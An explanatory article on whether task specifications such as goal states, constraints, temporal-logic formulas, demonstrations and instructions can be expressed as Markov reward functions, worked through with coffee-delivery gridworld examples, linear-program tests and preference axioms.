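# Task specifications other than reward functions, and whether they reduce to rewards

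## Rewards, policies and other ways to specify a task

A task specification is anything that determines which of an artificial agent's behaviors are acceptable or better than others. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, the usual specification is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step the agent takes. The agent tries to maximize the total. Designers can also name a goal state, limit some quantity, write a formula in temporal logic, record a person doing the task, or give instructions in English.

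Whether these other options reduce to rewards matters in practice as well as in mathematics. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that most reinforcement-learning algorithms need the objective as a reward that depends only on the latest step. A designer who can rewrite a constraint or a formula in that form can use those algorithms unchanged, but otherwise must find other methods or settle for a somewhat different task.

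### Environments and policies

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a small test world that we will also use here. A robot moves up, down, left or right on a grid that represents an office building. It picks up coffee by stepping onto the square with the coffee machine and delivers it by stepping onto the office square. Some squares hold decorations, which the robot breaks if it steps on them.

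The environment consists of a finite set of states (here, the squares), a finite set of actions (the four moves), the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a distribution over starting states. The next-state probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. Adding a reward function turns the environment into a Markov decision process, or MDP. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, and Subramani and colleagues separate the environment from the reward so that they can vary the task while keeping the environment fixed.

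A transition consists of a state, an action and the next state. A run is an endless sequence of transitions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may depend on everything that has happened so far and may be random. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy involves no randomness.

### Two ways of adding up rewards

A Markov reward R(s, a, s′) depends only on the latest transition, in which action a leads from state s to state s′. An endless run produces an endless list of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, and there are two common ways to turn this list into one number.

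The discounted return multiplies the reward at step t by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ lies below 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value of a policy is its expected discounted return. Suppose the robot earns 1 for delivering coffee and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes a four-move delivery on this kind of grid: left to the machine, right, down, and down again into the office. The reward arrives on the fourth move, at t = 3, so the return is 0.9³ = 0.729. A six-move route would return 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so discounting favours shorter routes without a separate instruction to hurry.

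The limit-average reward is the long-run average reward per step, the limit of (r₀ + … + r_{N−1})/N in expectation as N grows. For policies whose average does not converge, *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) uses the lower limit. If each cup earns a reward of 1, a robot that delivers a cup every eight steps forever scores 1/8, whether its first cup arrives at step 4 or step 4,000, while a robot that delivers one cup and stops scores 0. The discounted return instead gives little weight to late rewards. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, everything from step 50 onwards can add only about 0.05 to a total that could reach 10.

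### Value is linear in occupancy

Many of the later results depend on the simple geometry of discounted returns. The occupancy measure ν of a policy gives the expected discounted number of times the policy makes each transition, where a transition at step t counts as γᵗ. The entries of ν add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* derive the link between occupancy and value for rewards on state-action pairs, and the same steps work for transitions:

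1. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all transitions, of the probability of making that transition at step t times its reward.
2. Multiplying by γ to the power t and adding over all t gives the policy's value.
3. The two sums can change places, because the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. R(s, a, s′) is the same at every step, so it comes outside the sum over t, and what remains inside is ν(s, a, s′).

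The result is

V(π) = Σ ν(s, a, s′) · R(s, a, s′), summed over all transitions.

The third step needs the Markov assumption. If the reward for a transition depended on the robot's earlier history, we could not move R outside the sum.

Value is thus linear in the occupancy measure but not in the policy. The lecture notes give an example with two states. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 1 or move to the second for a reward of 1/2. In the second state, it can only stay, for a reward of 1/2 per step. If p is the probability that the agent stays whenever it is in the first state, and x is the occupancy of that choice, then x = p/(1 − γp), and with γ = 0.9 the value is 5 + x/2.

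| Probability p of staying | Occupancy x of staying | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 5.45 |
| 0.9 | 4.74 | 7.37 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

Moving p halfway from 0 to 1 covers less than a tenth of the distance in value. Moving x halfway covers exactly half.

A Markov reward therefore gives equal value to any two policies with the same occupancy measure, however differently they behave. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) proved in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that every policy with a memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy. In each state, the counterpart chooses each action with probability equal to that action's share of the original policy's discounted visits to the state. For example, suppose a robot at a drinks machine has a single state and two buttons, and serves coffee and tea in strict alternation, starting with coffee. With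 a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the coffee button has occupancy 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26 and the tea button about 4.74. A robot that picks coffee at random with probability 0.526 has the same occupancies. Every Markov reward on that single state gives the two robots equal value, although the random robot often serves coffee twice in a row and the alternating robot never does.

Linearity also limits what an optimal policy can look like. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the occupancy measures in a finite environment form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid with finitely many corners. Each corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic stationary policy. In the two-state example, the polytope is a line segment whose ends are "always leave" and "always stay". A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, though possibly at other points too,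 so every finite MDP with a Markov reward has an optimal deterministic stationary policy. *The Fundamental Theorem* contains the stronger result that one such policy is optimal from every starting state. Optimal deterministic stationary policies also exist for the limit average.

If only randomising policies satisfy a task, no Markov reward on the same states can have exactly those policies as its optima, because at least one deterministic policy will always be optimal too. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) also showed that a fixed Markov reward cannot in general capture goals that depend nonlinearly on the occupancy measure, such as a robot's goal of spreading its time evenly over all the rooms.

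### "Markov" depends on what the state records

The coffee errand, as described so far, does not have a Markov reward. The last move of the four-move route, down into the office, gives a reward of 1 if the robot has already been to the machine and 0 if it has not, even though the robot's position is the same in both cases. The route also passes twice through the square next to the machine, where the robot must turn left the first time and go down the second, so no deterministic policy based only on position can follow it.

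State augmentation adds a record of the relevant history to the state. Here, that record is a single bit for whether the robot is carrying coffee. The reward is then Markov on the enlarged state, so the results above apply.

The missing information can also be the time. *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (He and Cevher, 2023) notes that an objective with a fixed horizon calls for a policy that changes over time. For example, a robot with three steps left before closing has no reason to start a four-step errand, but it can take this into account only if its state includes the time.

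Whether a Markov reward can express a task therefore depends on how the states are defined. If a designer puts the entire history into the state, any reward on histories counts as Markov. But the number of states then grows very quickly with the length of the run, and the agent can't learn from repeated visits to a state because no state recurs. Most of the interesting results concern either a fixed set of states or a small, finite addition to it.

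### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that every goal or purpose amounts to the "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues trace the statement to 2004 and work out which preferences satisfy it, without affirming or refuting it.

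Other papers criticize the reward hypothesis more bluntly. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the field's dogmas, and Skalse and Abate titled a workshop paper *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, based on proofs about three families of task. Sutton himself has been less categorical than the hypothesis. In slides for their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, he and Barto ask whether a scalar reward is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not", but they call it "surprisingly flexible".

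Some of this disagreement is about what the hypothesis claims. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) distinguishes the advice that the field will move fastest by working on problems with a single objective from the factual claim that one reward function is enough for any problem. A counterexample can refute the factual claim without refuting the advice. Sutton's wording also leaves open whether the signal must be Markov, and on which states. The coffee errand fits the hypothesis if the signal may depend on whether the robot is carrying a cup, but it is much less clear that it fits if the signal may depend only on the robot's location.

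### Defining a task and conveying it

Abel and colleagues distinguish a task from the signal used to teach it, using a story about a designer, Alice, and a learner, Bob. Alice first decides what the task is, then chooses a signal that will get Bob to do it. Reward is an answer to the second problem, and Abel and colleagues leave open how Alice represents the task to herself. For example, she may know the whole floor plan and every decoration on it, while Bob sees only the square he is on.

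Keeping the two questions apart makes the reward hypothesis testable. If a task is just a reward function, then rewards express every task by definition. But if Alice can describe the task in some other way, one can check whether a given reward makes Bob do what she described. Success in this check can be defined in several ways, which lead to different theorems.

Reward can also leave a trail of "bread crumbs" that helps the agent learn faster, a second role that Abel and colleagues credit the researcher Sorg with identifying. Rewards added for this purpose can change the task. Suppose Alice tries to speed up the robot's learning by adding a hint of 0.2 each time it enters the square with the coffee machine, and that delivery ends the errand. With γ = 0.9, the four-move delivery now earns 0.2 + 0.729 = 0.929. Moving back and forth forever between the machine and the next square earns 0.2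 on every second step, or 0.2/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 1.05. A robot that maximises this reward from the same starting square never delivers the coffee.

### Five ways to ask for coffee

Alice could leave rewards aside and specify the errand in any of these forms:

- A goal state is a state, or a set of states, for the agent to reach: the robot is in the office with a full cup.
- A constraint keeps one expected total within a limit while the agent maximises another: deliver as many cups as possible, with an expected (discounted) number of broken decorations of at most 0.01.
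- A temporal-logic formula is true or false of a whole run: no decoration breaks until the coffee has reached the office.
- Demonstrations are recorded runs by someone who already does the job well: an assistant fetches coffee twenty times and the robot receives the recordings.
- An instruction is a sentence in ordinary language: "Get me a coffee, please."

A goal state, a constraint or a formula determines which policies are better once the environment is fixed and Alice has chosen a way to score policies, such as the probability that the formula comes out true. A formula also needs a labelling function, which maps each transition to the statements that are true of it, so that "the coffee has reached the office" refers to a particular kind of event on the grid.

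Demonstrations and instructions leave more of the task open to interpretation. Twenty recordings in which the assistant walks around a vase are compatible with both a rule against breaking vases and a habit of keeping to the left. An instruction omits whatever the speaker takes for granted. In *VLABench* (2024), a benchmark for robots that follow requests in ordinary language, one task begins with a casual request for coffee, and the robot has to infer that the person wants it without milk or sugar. Someone has to settle what Alice meant before there is a definite task to compare with a reward function.

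## What it means to translate a task into a reward without loss

Whether a reward function loses anything of Alice's task depends on what she needs it to preserve.

### Four things a reward can preserve

In one office, the robot makes a single choice at the start. It can take the corridor, which always leads to a delivered coffee, take a shortcut, which works nine times in ten, or stay where it is. Alice scores a policy by its probability of delivery. The table compares her scores with the total reward for each choice under three candidate reward functions.

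| Choice | Probability of delivery | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

**One optimal policy.** Reward A is zero throughout, so the corridor is optimal under it, but so is everything else. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) mentions the zero reward as a well-known example that fits any policy, and rules it out by assuming that the given policy takes every optimal action with nonzero probability.

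**The whole set of optimal policies.** Under reward B, only the corridor is optimal, as it should be. For a fixed environment and discount factor, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) characterises all the changes to a reward that leave the optimal actions unchanged. Such changes can still alter how the other policies rank. Under reward B, staying put ranks above the shortcut, so a robot that has not yet found the corridor learns to do nothing.

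**The order of all policies.** Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, and Subramani and colleagues use the stricter test that a reward must rank all policies correctly. They do so because finding an optimal policy is often infeasible, so the ranking has to be right for the imperfect policies that an algorithm might produce. Reward C ranks the three choices correctly but fails once the robot may randomise. A robot that takes the corridor with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays put delivers less often than one that takes the shortcut (0.8 against 0.9), yet it earns more reward (0.8 against 0.6). To rank the random policies correctly as well, the reward for the shortcut must be nine tenths of the way from the worst choice's reward to the best's.

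**Near-optimality.** Learning algorithms usually stop at a policy that is close to optimal for the reward, and Alice wants it to be close to optimal for her task too. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) call a reduction robust if for every tolerance ε there is a tolerance ε′ such that any policy within ε′ of the best reward is within ε of the best score on the original task.

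A reward can have exactly the right optimal policies and still fail this last test. Suppose the robot stands beside a vase, Alice wants the vase never to break, and the reward is −1 when it breaks and 0 otherwise. The optimal policies are exactly those that never knock it over. Now consider a policy that knocks it over with probability 0.001 at each step. With γ = 0.9, its expected return is −0.001/(1 − 0.9 × 0.999), or about −0.0099, which is within 0.01 of the optimum. But the vase eventually breaks with probability 1, so the policy is as bad as possible on Alice's score. Lowering the probability can bring the return arbitrarily close to 0, but the vase still eventually breaks with probability 1 as long as the probability at each step stays fixed above 0. Alur and colleagues prove that, in general, rules about staying safe forever have no robust reduction to discounted reward if each step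 in the new environment uses at most one step in the old.

### What the designer knows and what the state records

Some changes to a reward are harmless in every environment. The best-known one, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a run the additions cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which no policy can affect. Alice could have used this for her hint at the coffee machine. If Φ is 0.2 on the machine's square and 0 elsewhere, the robot gains 0.18 when it enters the square and loses 0.2 when it leaves one step later. Discounting reduces that loss to 0.18, so moving back and forth earns nothing.

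Other changes to the reward are harmless only for particular transition probabilities. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for pushing a door, whether or not it opens. If the door opens half the time, Alice can instead give 2 when it opens and 0 when it doesn't without changing the expected reward. In an office where the door opens nine times in ten, the new reward averages 1.8 per push, and the order of policies may change.

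Alice often has to write the reward before she knows these probabilities. Alur and colleagues build this into their definition. The learner knows the states S, the actions A, the starting state s₀ and the labelling function L, but it can only sample transitions from a simulator. An optimality-preserving translation is a computable function that turns (S, A, s₀, L, φ), where φ is the original specification, into a new specification φ′ such that

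every policy optimal for φ′ is optimal for φ, for all transition probabilities P.

The translation must choose φ′ without knowing P, and φ′ must work for every possible P. Every policy that is optimal under φ′ must also be optimal for the original task, though some of the original optimal policies may be lost. A reward that prefers the shorter of two equally reliable routes is therefore acceptable. The zero reward makes every policy optimal, so it fails unless every policy was already optimal. In some environments, even "reach the goal eventually" has no such translation into discounted reward.

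Alur and colleagues also define reductions that may enlarge the state. Each new state contains an old one plus extra information, the new simulator calls the old one, and a fixed rule converts policies for the new environment back into policies for the original. One such reduction adds the bit that records whether the robot is carrying coffee. Alice can add it without knowing how often the robot slips, since the bit changes whenever the robot actually reaches the machine.

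A less obvious example removes a variable discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.9 everywhere except in the lift, where it is 0.72. The reduction adds a dead-end state with no rewards and sends the robot there from the lift with probability 0.2. It multiplies rewards for leaving the lift by 1.25 and gives them only if the robot avoids the dead end. The expected immediate reward is unchanged because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and future rewards are still weighted by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The result is an MDP with a single discount factor, and the construction does not use the original transition probabilities.

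The two choices give four settings, and in each of them Alice can ask for any of the four kinds of preservation.

| | Same states | Enlarged states |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward may depend on the transition probabilities** | Alice tailors a reward to one known office | Alice adds memory, then tunes the reward or the discount factor to one known office |
| **One translation must work for all probabilities** | Optimality-preserving translation | Optimality-preserving reduction, such as the coffee bit |

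The answer can depend on which of the two rows is used. Skalse and Abate consider instructions about what the robot could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". If Alice knows that only the storeroom door locks behind the robot, she can penalise entering the storeroom, which is an ordinary Markov reward. In a building where a different door locks, that reward penalises the wrong room. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward which depends on the transition function has an ordinary equivalent for each particular transition function. Inserting the known transition function gives an ordinary reward that orders policies the same way. No single ordinary reward is equivalent for all transition functions, unless the dependence never affected the order. Skalse and Abate do not consider writing a separate reward for each environment a satisfactory solution, because Alice would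 have to list every state from which the robot can get back. That requires the detailed knowledge of the environment that reinforcement learning is meant to do without.

### Why rewarding the right actions is not enough

There is a quick argument that every task reduces to reward. If π is the deterministic stationary policy that does the task best, a reward function can give 0 when the robot takes the action π(s) in state s, and −1 when it takes any other action. Following π earns a total of 0 and no policy can earn more, so π is optimal. Skalse and Abate accept this argument and conclude that asking whether a reward can express a task is "rather trivial" if the task is just one such policy.

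The argument does not help Alice if she does not know π. Suppose the robot can get coffee through a left door or a right door, but has only one attempt. In one office, the left door opens with probability 0.9 and the right with 0.5, so the robot should go left. In another office the probabilities are swapped, so it should go right. The task "Deliver the coffee" applies to both offices, but a reward for going left makes going left optimal in both, so it is not an optimality-preserving translation. To reward the better door, Alice has to work out which one it is, which is the problem she wanted the robot to solve. If she already knows the answer for every state, she can program the robot directly.

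The reward also ranks imperfect policies badly, because it counts departures from π and ignores their consequences. With γ = 0.9, a harmless pause at step 0 lowers the return by 1, while smashing a vase at step 10 lowers it by only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

The same construction does show which sets of policies can be exactly the optimal ones, where a policy has to be optimal from every state. Skalse and Abate prove that these are the sets you can get by listing the permitted actions for each state and including every policy that takes only permitted actions. A reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for the rest makes exactly those policies optimal. Conversely, for any reward, an action's value in a given state is the same under every optimal policy, so the permitted actions are the ones with the highest value. What the robot may do in one state therefore cannot depend on what it does in another.

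"Always move in the same direction" breaks this rule. On a grid of nine squares, it has four acceptable policies: always up, always down, always left and always right. If all four are optimal, then every direction is optimal on every square, so all 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic policies are optimal too.

### Three ways to describe a task

Abel and colleagues study tasks that contain more information than one best policy. They illustrate the need for this with a small grid that has a goal square and a fire. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" identifies the best behaviour, but leaves open whether walking into the fire is worse than never leaving the start. They let Alice describe her task in one of three ways:

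- A set of acceptable policies. In the strict version, the reward must make all of them optimal and every other policy worse. In the looser version, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one.
- A partial order on policies. Alice can mark some policies as excellent, some as good and some as bad, and leave others unranked. The values under the reward must agree with every comparison she makes.
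- A partial order on runs of a fixed length N. For example, Alice may prefer runs that reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least reach an intermediate point within twenty. The discounted returns over N steps must agree with her comparisons.

Abel and colleagues consider only deterministic stationary policies, measure value from the starting state, and treat the discount factor as part of the environment. Their test is therefore easier to pass than one that also requires the reward to order stochastic policies correctly. Even so, they prove that each of the three types of description can specify tasks that no Markov reward can express.

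One counterexample depends on a state the robot never reaches. Alice wants the robot to take action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the second, and accepts no other policy. But no action leads out of the first state, so a policy that takes action 2 in both states behaves identically and has the same value under any reward. This failure matters little because Alice could never observe a difference between the two policies.

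The other counterexample is more serious. Two rooms each have a button for coffee (1) and a button for tea (2). The robot presses one button in each room and then moves to the other room, whichever button it pressed. Alice wants coffee in one room and tea in the other, and does not mind which room has which.

Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for the two buttons in the first room, where the robot starts, and y₁ and y₂ the rewards in the second. The robot is in the first room at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and in the second at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. A policy that presses button i in the first room and j in the second has value

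Vᵢⱼ = (xᵢ + γyⱼ)/(1 − γ²).

Adding the values in pairs gives

V₁₁ + V₂₂ = (x₁ + x₂ + γy₁ + γy₂)/(1 − γ²) = V₁₂ + V₂₁.

If both mixed policies are optimal with value V*, the right-hand side is 2V*, so V₁₁ and V₂₂ also add up to 2V*. Neither can exceed V*, so both must equal it, and coffee in both rooms and tea in both rooms are optimal too. The looser version fails for the same reason, because if each mixed policy had a higher value than each matching one, V₁₂ + V₂₁ would be larger than V₁₁ + V₂₂, but the two sums are equal.

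Setting γ = 0.9, x₁ = 1, y₁ = 1/0.9 and the other two rewards to 0 gives both mixed policies the same value, 1/0.19 ≈ 5.26. But coffee in both rooms has value 2/0.19 ≈ 10.53, so the robot chooses that instead of what Alice wants.

The same example rules out a reward for the corresponding order on policies and, when runs have two steps, for the order on runs. It also conflicts with one of the axioms that characterise Markov rewards. Abel and colleagues note that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities does not help.

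The two versions of the first description give different results for a slightly different task, in which Alice accepts every policy except tea in both rooms. No reward satisfies the strict version, because any reward that makes the three acceptable policies optimal also makes the fourth optimal. A reward of 1 for coffee and 0 for tea satisfies the looser version, because it gives the acceptable policies values of 10, 5.26 and 4.74 and the unacceptable one a value of 0.

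Adding memory to the state also helps. If the state in the second room records which button the robot pressed in the first, Alice can give a reward of 1 for pressing the other button. But with these enlarged states, a robot that swaps the drinks at random from round to round is also optimal, and it follows neither of the two policies Alice listed. If she wants a fixed arrangement, the state must permanently record the robot's first choice.

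### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

Given a known environment and an explicit task, Abel and colleagues can compute the answer with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. It applies because value is linear in the rewards once the occupancy measures are known. For a set of acceptable policies, the procedure is:

1. List the "fringe": all unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
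2. Compute the occupancy measure of every acceptable policy and every fringe policy from the transition probabilities.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require all acceptable policies to have equal value, and each fringe policy to fall short of that value by at least a margin ε.
4. Make ε as large as possible, with the rewards kept within some fixed range. If the largest ε is above 0, return the rewards. Otherwise report that no reward exists.

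Using the fringe reduces the number of comparisons. With four states and three actions, there are 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies, and each has eight neighbours that choose a different action in exactly one state. If two policies are acceptable, the program compares them with at most 16 others instead of 79.

Checking the fringe is enough because any policy can be improved to an optimal one by changing one state at a time, without ever losing value. If the starting policy is acceptable, this path never leaves the acceptable set, because the first step outside would land on a fringe policy of lower value. So some optimal policy is acceptable. If the starting policy is unacceptable, the path to that optimal policy must pass through the fringe. The starting policy is therefore no better than some fringe policy, which makes it worse than every acceptable policy.

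In the two-room example, the fringe consists of coffee in both rooms and tea in both rooms. The constraints are V₁₂ = V₂₁, V₁₂ ≥ V₁₁ + ε and V₁₂ ≥ V₂₂ + ε. Adding the two inequalities gives 2V₁₂ ≥ V₁₁ + V₂₂ + 2ε. But V₁₁ + V₂₂ = 2V₁₂, so ε cannot be positive and the program reports failure.

For orders on policies or runs, each comparison becomes one constraint. In all three cases the running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and of Alice's description, though a complete list of policies can itself be enormous. This result also requires that rewards can take any real value. If they can only be 0 or 1, deciding whether some reward fits a list of policy comparisons is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all cases.

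Abel and colleagues suggest in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* (2022) that if the program reports failure, Alice can take this as a warning that the state may contain too little information. But the program does not solve the problem of the unknown policy, because Alice must supply the transition probabilities and say which policies are acceptable before running it.

### How often random tasks fail

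Abel and colleagues tested whether inexpressible tasks are rare by running the program on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each data point. By default, the environments had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. They varied the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed.

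In nearly every setting, some of the tasks could not be expressed by any reward. The looser version was expressible more often than the strict one. The share of expressible tasks fell as the sets of policies grew larger and as the policies in them became less alike. The second trend fits the two-room example, where the acceptable policies differ in every state. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose. Random sets of policies are also unlike the tasks people usually want done, so the experiment shows that failures are common among all possible tasks, but Alice can't use it to estimate how likely her own task is to fail.

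In a second experiment, they compared a computed reward with a conventional one on the grid with the fire. The robot slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. The two acceptable policies were so cautious that, next to the fire, they moved in a safe direction and relied on a slip to make progress. Over 50 runs, a standard learning algorithm soon matched one of these policies when trained on the computed reward. When trained on the conventional reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. Neither behaviour is better in itself, but a designer who wanted the cautious policies would not have got them from the conventional reward.

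### One task in several environments

A task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Abel and colleagues prove this with an example of two buildings, each with rooms X and Y, in which a robot starts in either room with equal probability. Alice wants the robot to take action 1 in X and action 2 in Y. In the first building, action 1 keeps the robot in place and action 2 moves it to the other room, so a robot following Alice's policy ends up in X and stays there. A reward of 1 for being in X and −1 for being in Y produces this behavior. In the second building, the actions have the opposite effects, so the robot ends up in Y under the same policy, and the rewards have to be reversed.

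This proof assumes that rewards depend only on the state. If Alice can reward actions, rewarding action 1 in X and action 2 in Y works in both buildings. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for richer rewards. For rewards on state-action pairs, one is easy to construct from an order on policies.

Return to the coffee and tea buttons, and suppose Alice ranks coffee in both rooms first, the two mixed policies equal second, and tea in both rooms last. Let d be the extra reward for coffee over tea in the first room, and e the extra reward in the second. In the original building, with γ = 0.9, the rooms have occupancies of 5.26 and 4.74, so the mixed policies tie only if d = 0.9e. In another building, the robot moves to the second room after one step and stays there. The occupancies are 1 and 9, and a tie requires d = 9e. Each building has a suitable reward, but only d = e = 0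 satisfies both equations, and then all four policies tie. (A reward that also depends on the next state escapes this example, because staying in the second room and leaving it are different transitions.)

Alice can put the constraints for a finite list of environments with the same states and actions into one linear program, which either finds a common reward or shows that none exists. This method cannot establish that an optimality-preserving translation exists, because the translation has to work for infinitely many transition probabilities, so each kind of specification needs its own proof.

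## Which preferences a Markov reward can represent

The linear program of Abel and colleagues tests one task in one known environment. Bowling and colleagues use five axioms to identify the preferences that have a Markov reward whatever the transition probabilities are. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used them in the 1940s to justify maximising expected utility. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth, which Alice breaks when she wants coffee in one room and tea in the other.

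### Four axioms for choices under risk

A history is a finite list of transitions. Because the office and the robot may both behave randomly, Alice compares probability distributions over histories, or lotteries. A ≿ B means that she likes lottery A at least as much as B, and A ∼ B that she is indifferent. The mixture pA + (1 − p)C gives her A with probability p and C otherwise. The four axioms apply to all lotteries A, B and C:

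- Completeness: A ≿ B or B ≿ A. Alice can compare a run in which the robot delivers coffee but breaks a decoration with a run in which it does neither, even if she turns out to be indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. If she likes coffee at least as much as tea, and tea at least as much as water, she likes coffee at least as much as water.
- Independence: A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for any p strictly between 0 and 1. If she prefers coffee to tea, she also prefers a 30% chance of coffee to a 30% chance of tea, provided that she gets nothing the other 70% of the time in both cases.
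- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B for some p. If she ranks coffee above tea and tea above nothing, some gamble between coffee and nothing is exactly as good to her as a certain cup of tea.

These break-even gambles turn preferences into numbers. If coffee has utility 1, nothing has utility 0, and Alice is indifferent between getting tea for sure and a 60% chance of coffee (otherwise nothing), then tea has utility 0.6. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies the four axioms exactly when some utility function u ranks all lotteries by their expected utility. This u is unique up to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant.

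The four axioms are already enough for a reward of a kind. Write h·t for history h followed by transition t, and give the empty history utility 0. The reward for t can then be the utility it adds:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

Over a run, the intermediate terms cancel and the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But this reward depends on the history h. Suppose Alice gives utility 1 to one coffee and one tea, in either order, and 0 to two of the same drink or to a single drink. Pressing the coffee button in the second room then gives a reward of 1 if the robot pressed tea in the first room and 0 if it pressed coffee. As Bowling and colleagues note, an agent may need to remember its entire past to compute such a reward.

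### Temporal γ-indifference

The fifth axiom concerns what happens when the same transition t comes before two different futures, A and B. It requires Alice's preference between them to keep its direction, and its strength to change by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 that depends only on t. In terms of utility,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

An axiom about preferences cannot mention utilities, so Bowling and colleagues rewrite this as a comparison of lotteries. Moving the negative terms across and dividing by 1 + γ(t) makes the coefficients on each side add up to 1, so that they can serve as probabilities. If p stands for 1/(1 + γ(t)), the axiom is

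p(t·A) + (1 − p)B ∼ p(t·B) + (1 − p)A.

Let t be a wait for the lift, A a cup of coffee and B nothing. If γ(t) = 1, both sides are fair coin tosses. The first gives a wait followed by coffee on heads, and neither a wait nor coffee on tails. The second gives a wait followed by nothing on heads, and coffee at once on tails. Alice has an even chance of waiting and an even chance of coffee either way, and she does not mind whether she gets both together. If γ(t) = 0.9, she needs a 52.6% chance of the delayed coffee to match a 47.4% chance of the immediate one.

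The Markov reward theorem of Bowling and colleagues states that a preference satisfies all five axioms exactly when it has a utility function of the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with utility 0 for the empty history.

To prove this, let r(t) be the utility of the one-step history t. If A is h and B is the empty history, the equation for utilities becomes u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t)u(h), which rearranges to the formula. Conversely, the formula makes u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equal to r(t) for every h, so any two futures satisfy the fifth axiom.

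Alice can find both the reward and the discount from very short histories alone. If one delivery has utility 1 and two in a row have utility 1.9, the reward for a delivery is 1 and its discount is 1.9/1 − 1 = 0.9.

The two-room task fails the fifth axiom. Let A be pressing coffee in the second room and B pressing tea there. If the robot pressed coffee in the first room, Alice wants tea next, so u(t·B) > u(t·A). Discounting cannot reverse a preference, because γ(t) cannot be negative. This therefore requires u(B) > u(A). If the robot pressed tea first, she wants coffee next, which contradicts this by requiring u(A) > u(B). Alice's wish is coherent, and the utilities of 1 and 0 above satisfy the other four axioms, so the fifth axiom is better understood as a condition on what the transitions record than as a test of her rationality.

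### The discount may vary

The theorem allows the discount factor to differ from step to step, whereas a standard MDP fixes it. Over three steps, the utility is r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). A factor of 0 ends the task, because later rewards don't count, and a factor of 1 at every step gives a plain sum of the rewards.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) showed that some reasonable preferences do not fit any fixed discount factor. Its example is a walk along a cliff with high, middle and low paths. The walker can drop one level per step but can never climb back up.

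| Plan | Utility | Value with γ fixed at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| Middle path, dropping to low at once | 80 | 80 |
| Middle path for one step, then dropping to low | 70 | 70 |
| High path, dropping to middle and then low at once | 70 | 70 |
| High path for one step, then dropping twice | 60 | 60 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |

With γ = 0.9, the second and third rows fix the reward for a step along the middle path at 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, and the next two rows fix the reward for a step along the high path at 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Following the middle path forever is then worth −20 and following the high path forever is worth −30, so the last two plans come out in the wrong order. The same happens for any fixed γ below 1, because the reward for a step along the middle path exceeds the reward for a step along the high path by 10(1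 − γ). If the discount can vary, all the utilities for those steps can be reproduced with a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5 on the high path, and a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875 on the middle path.

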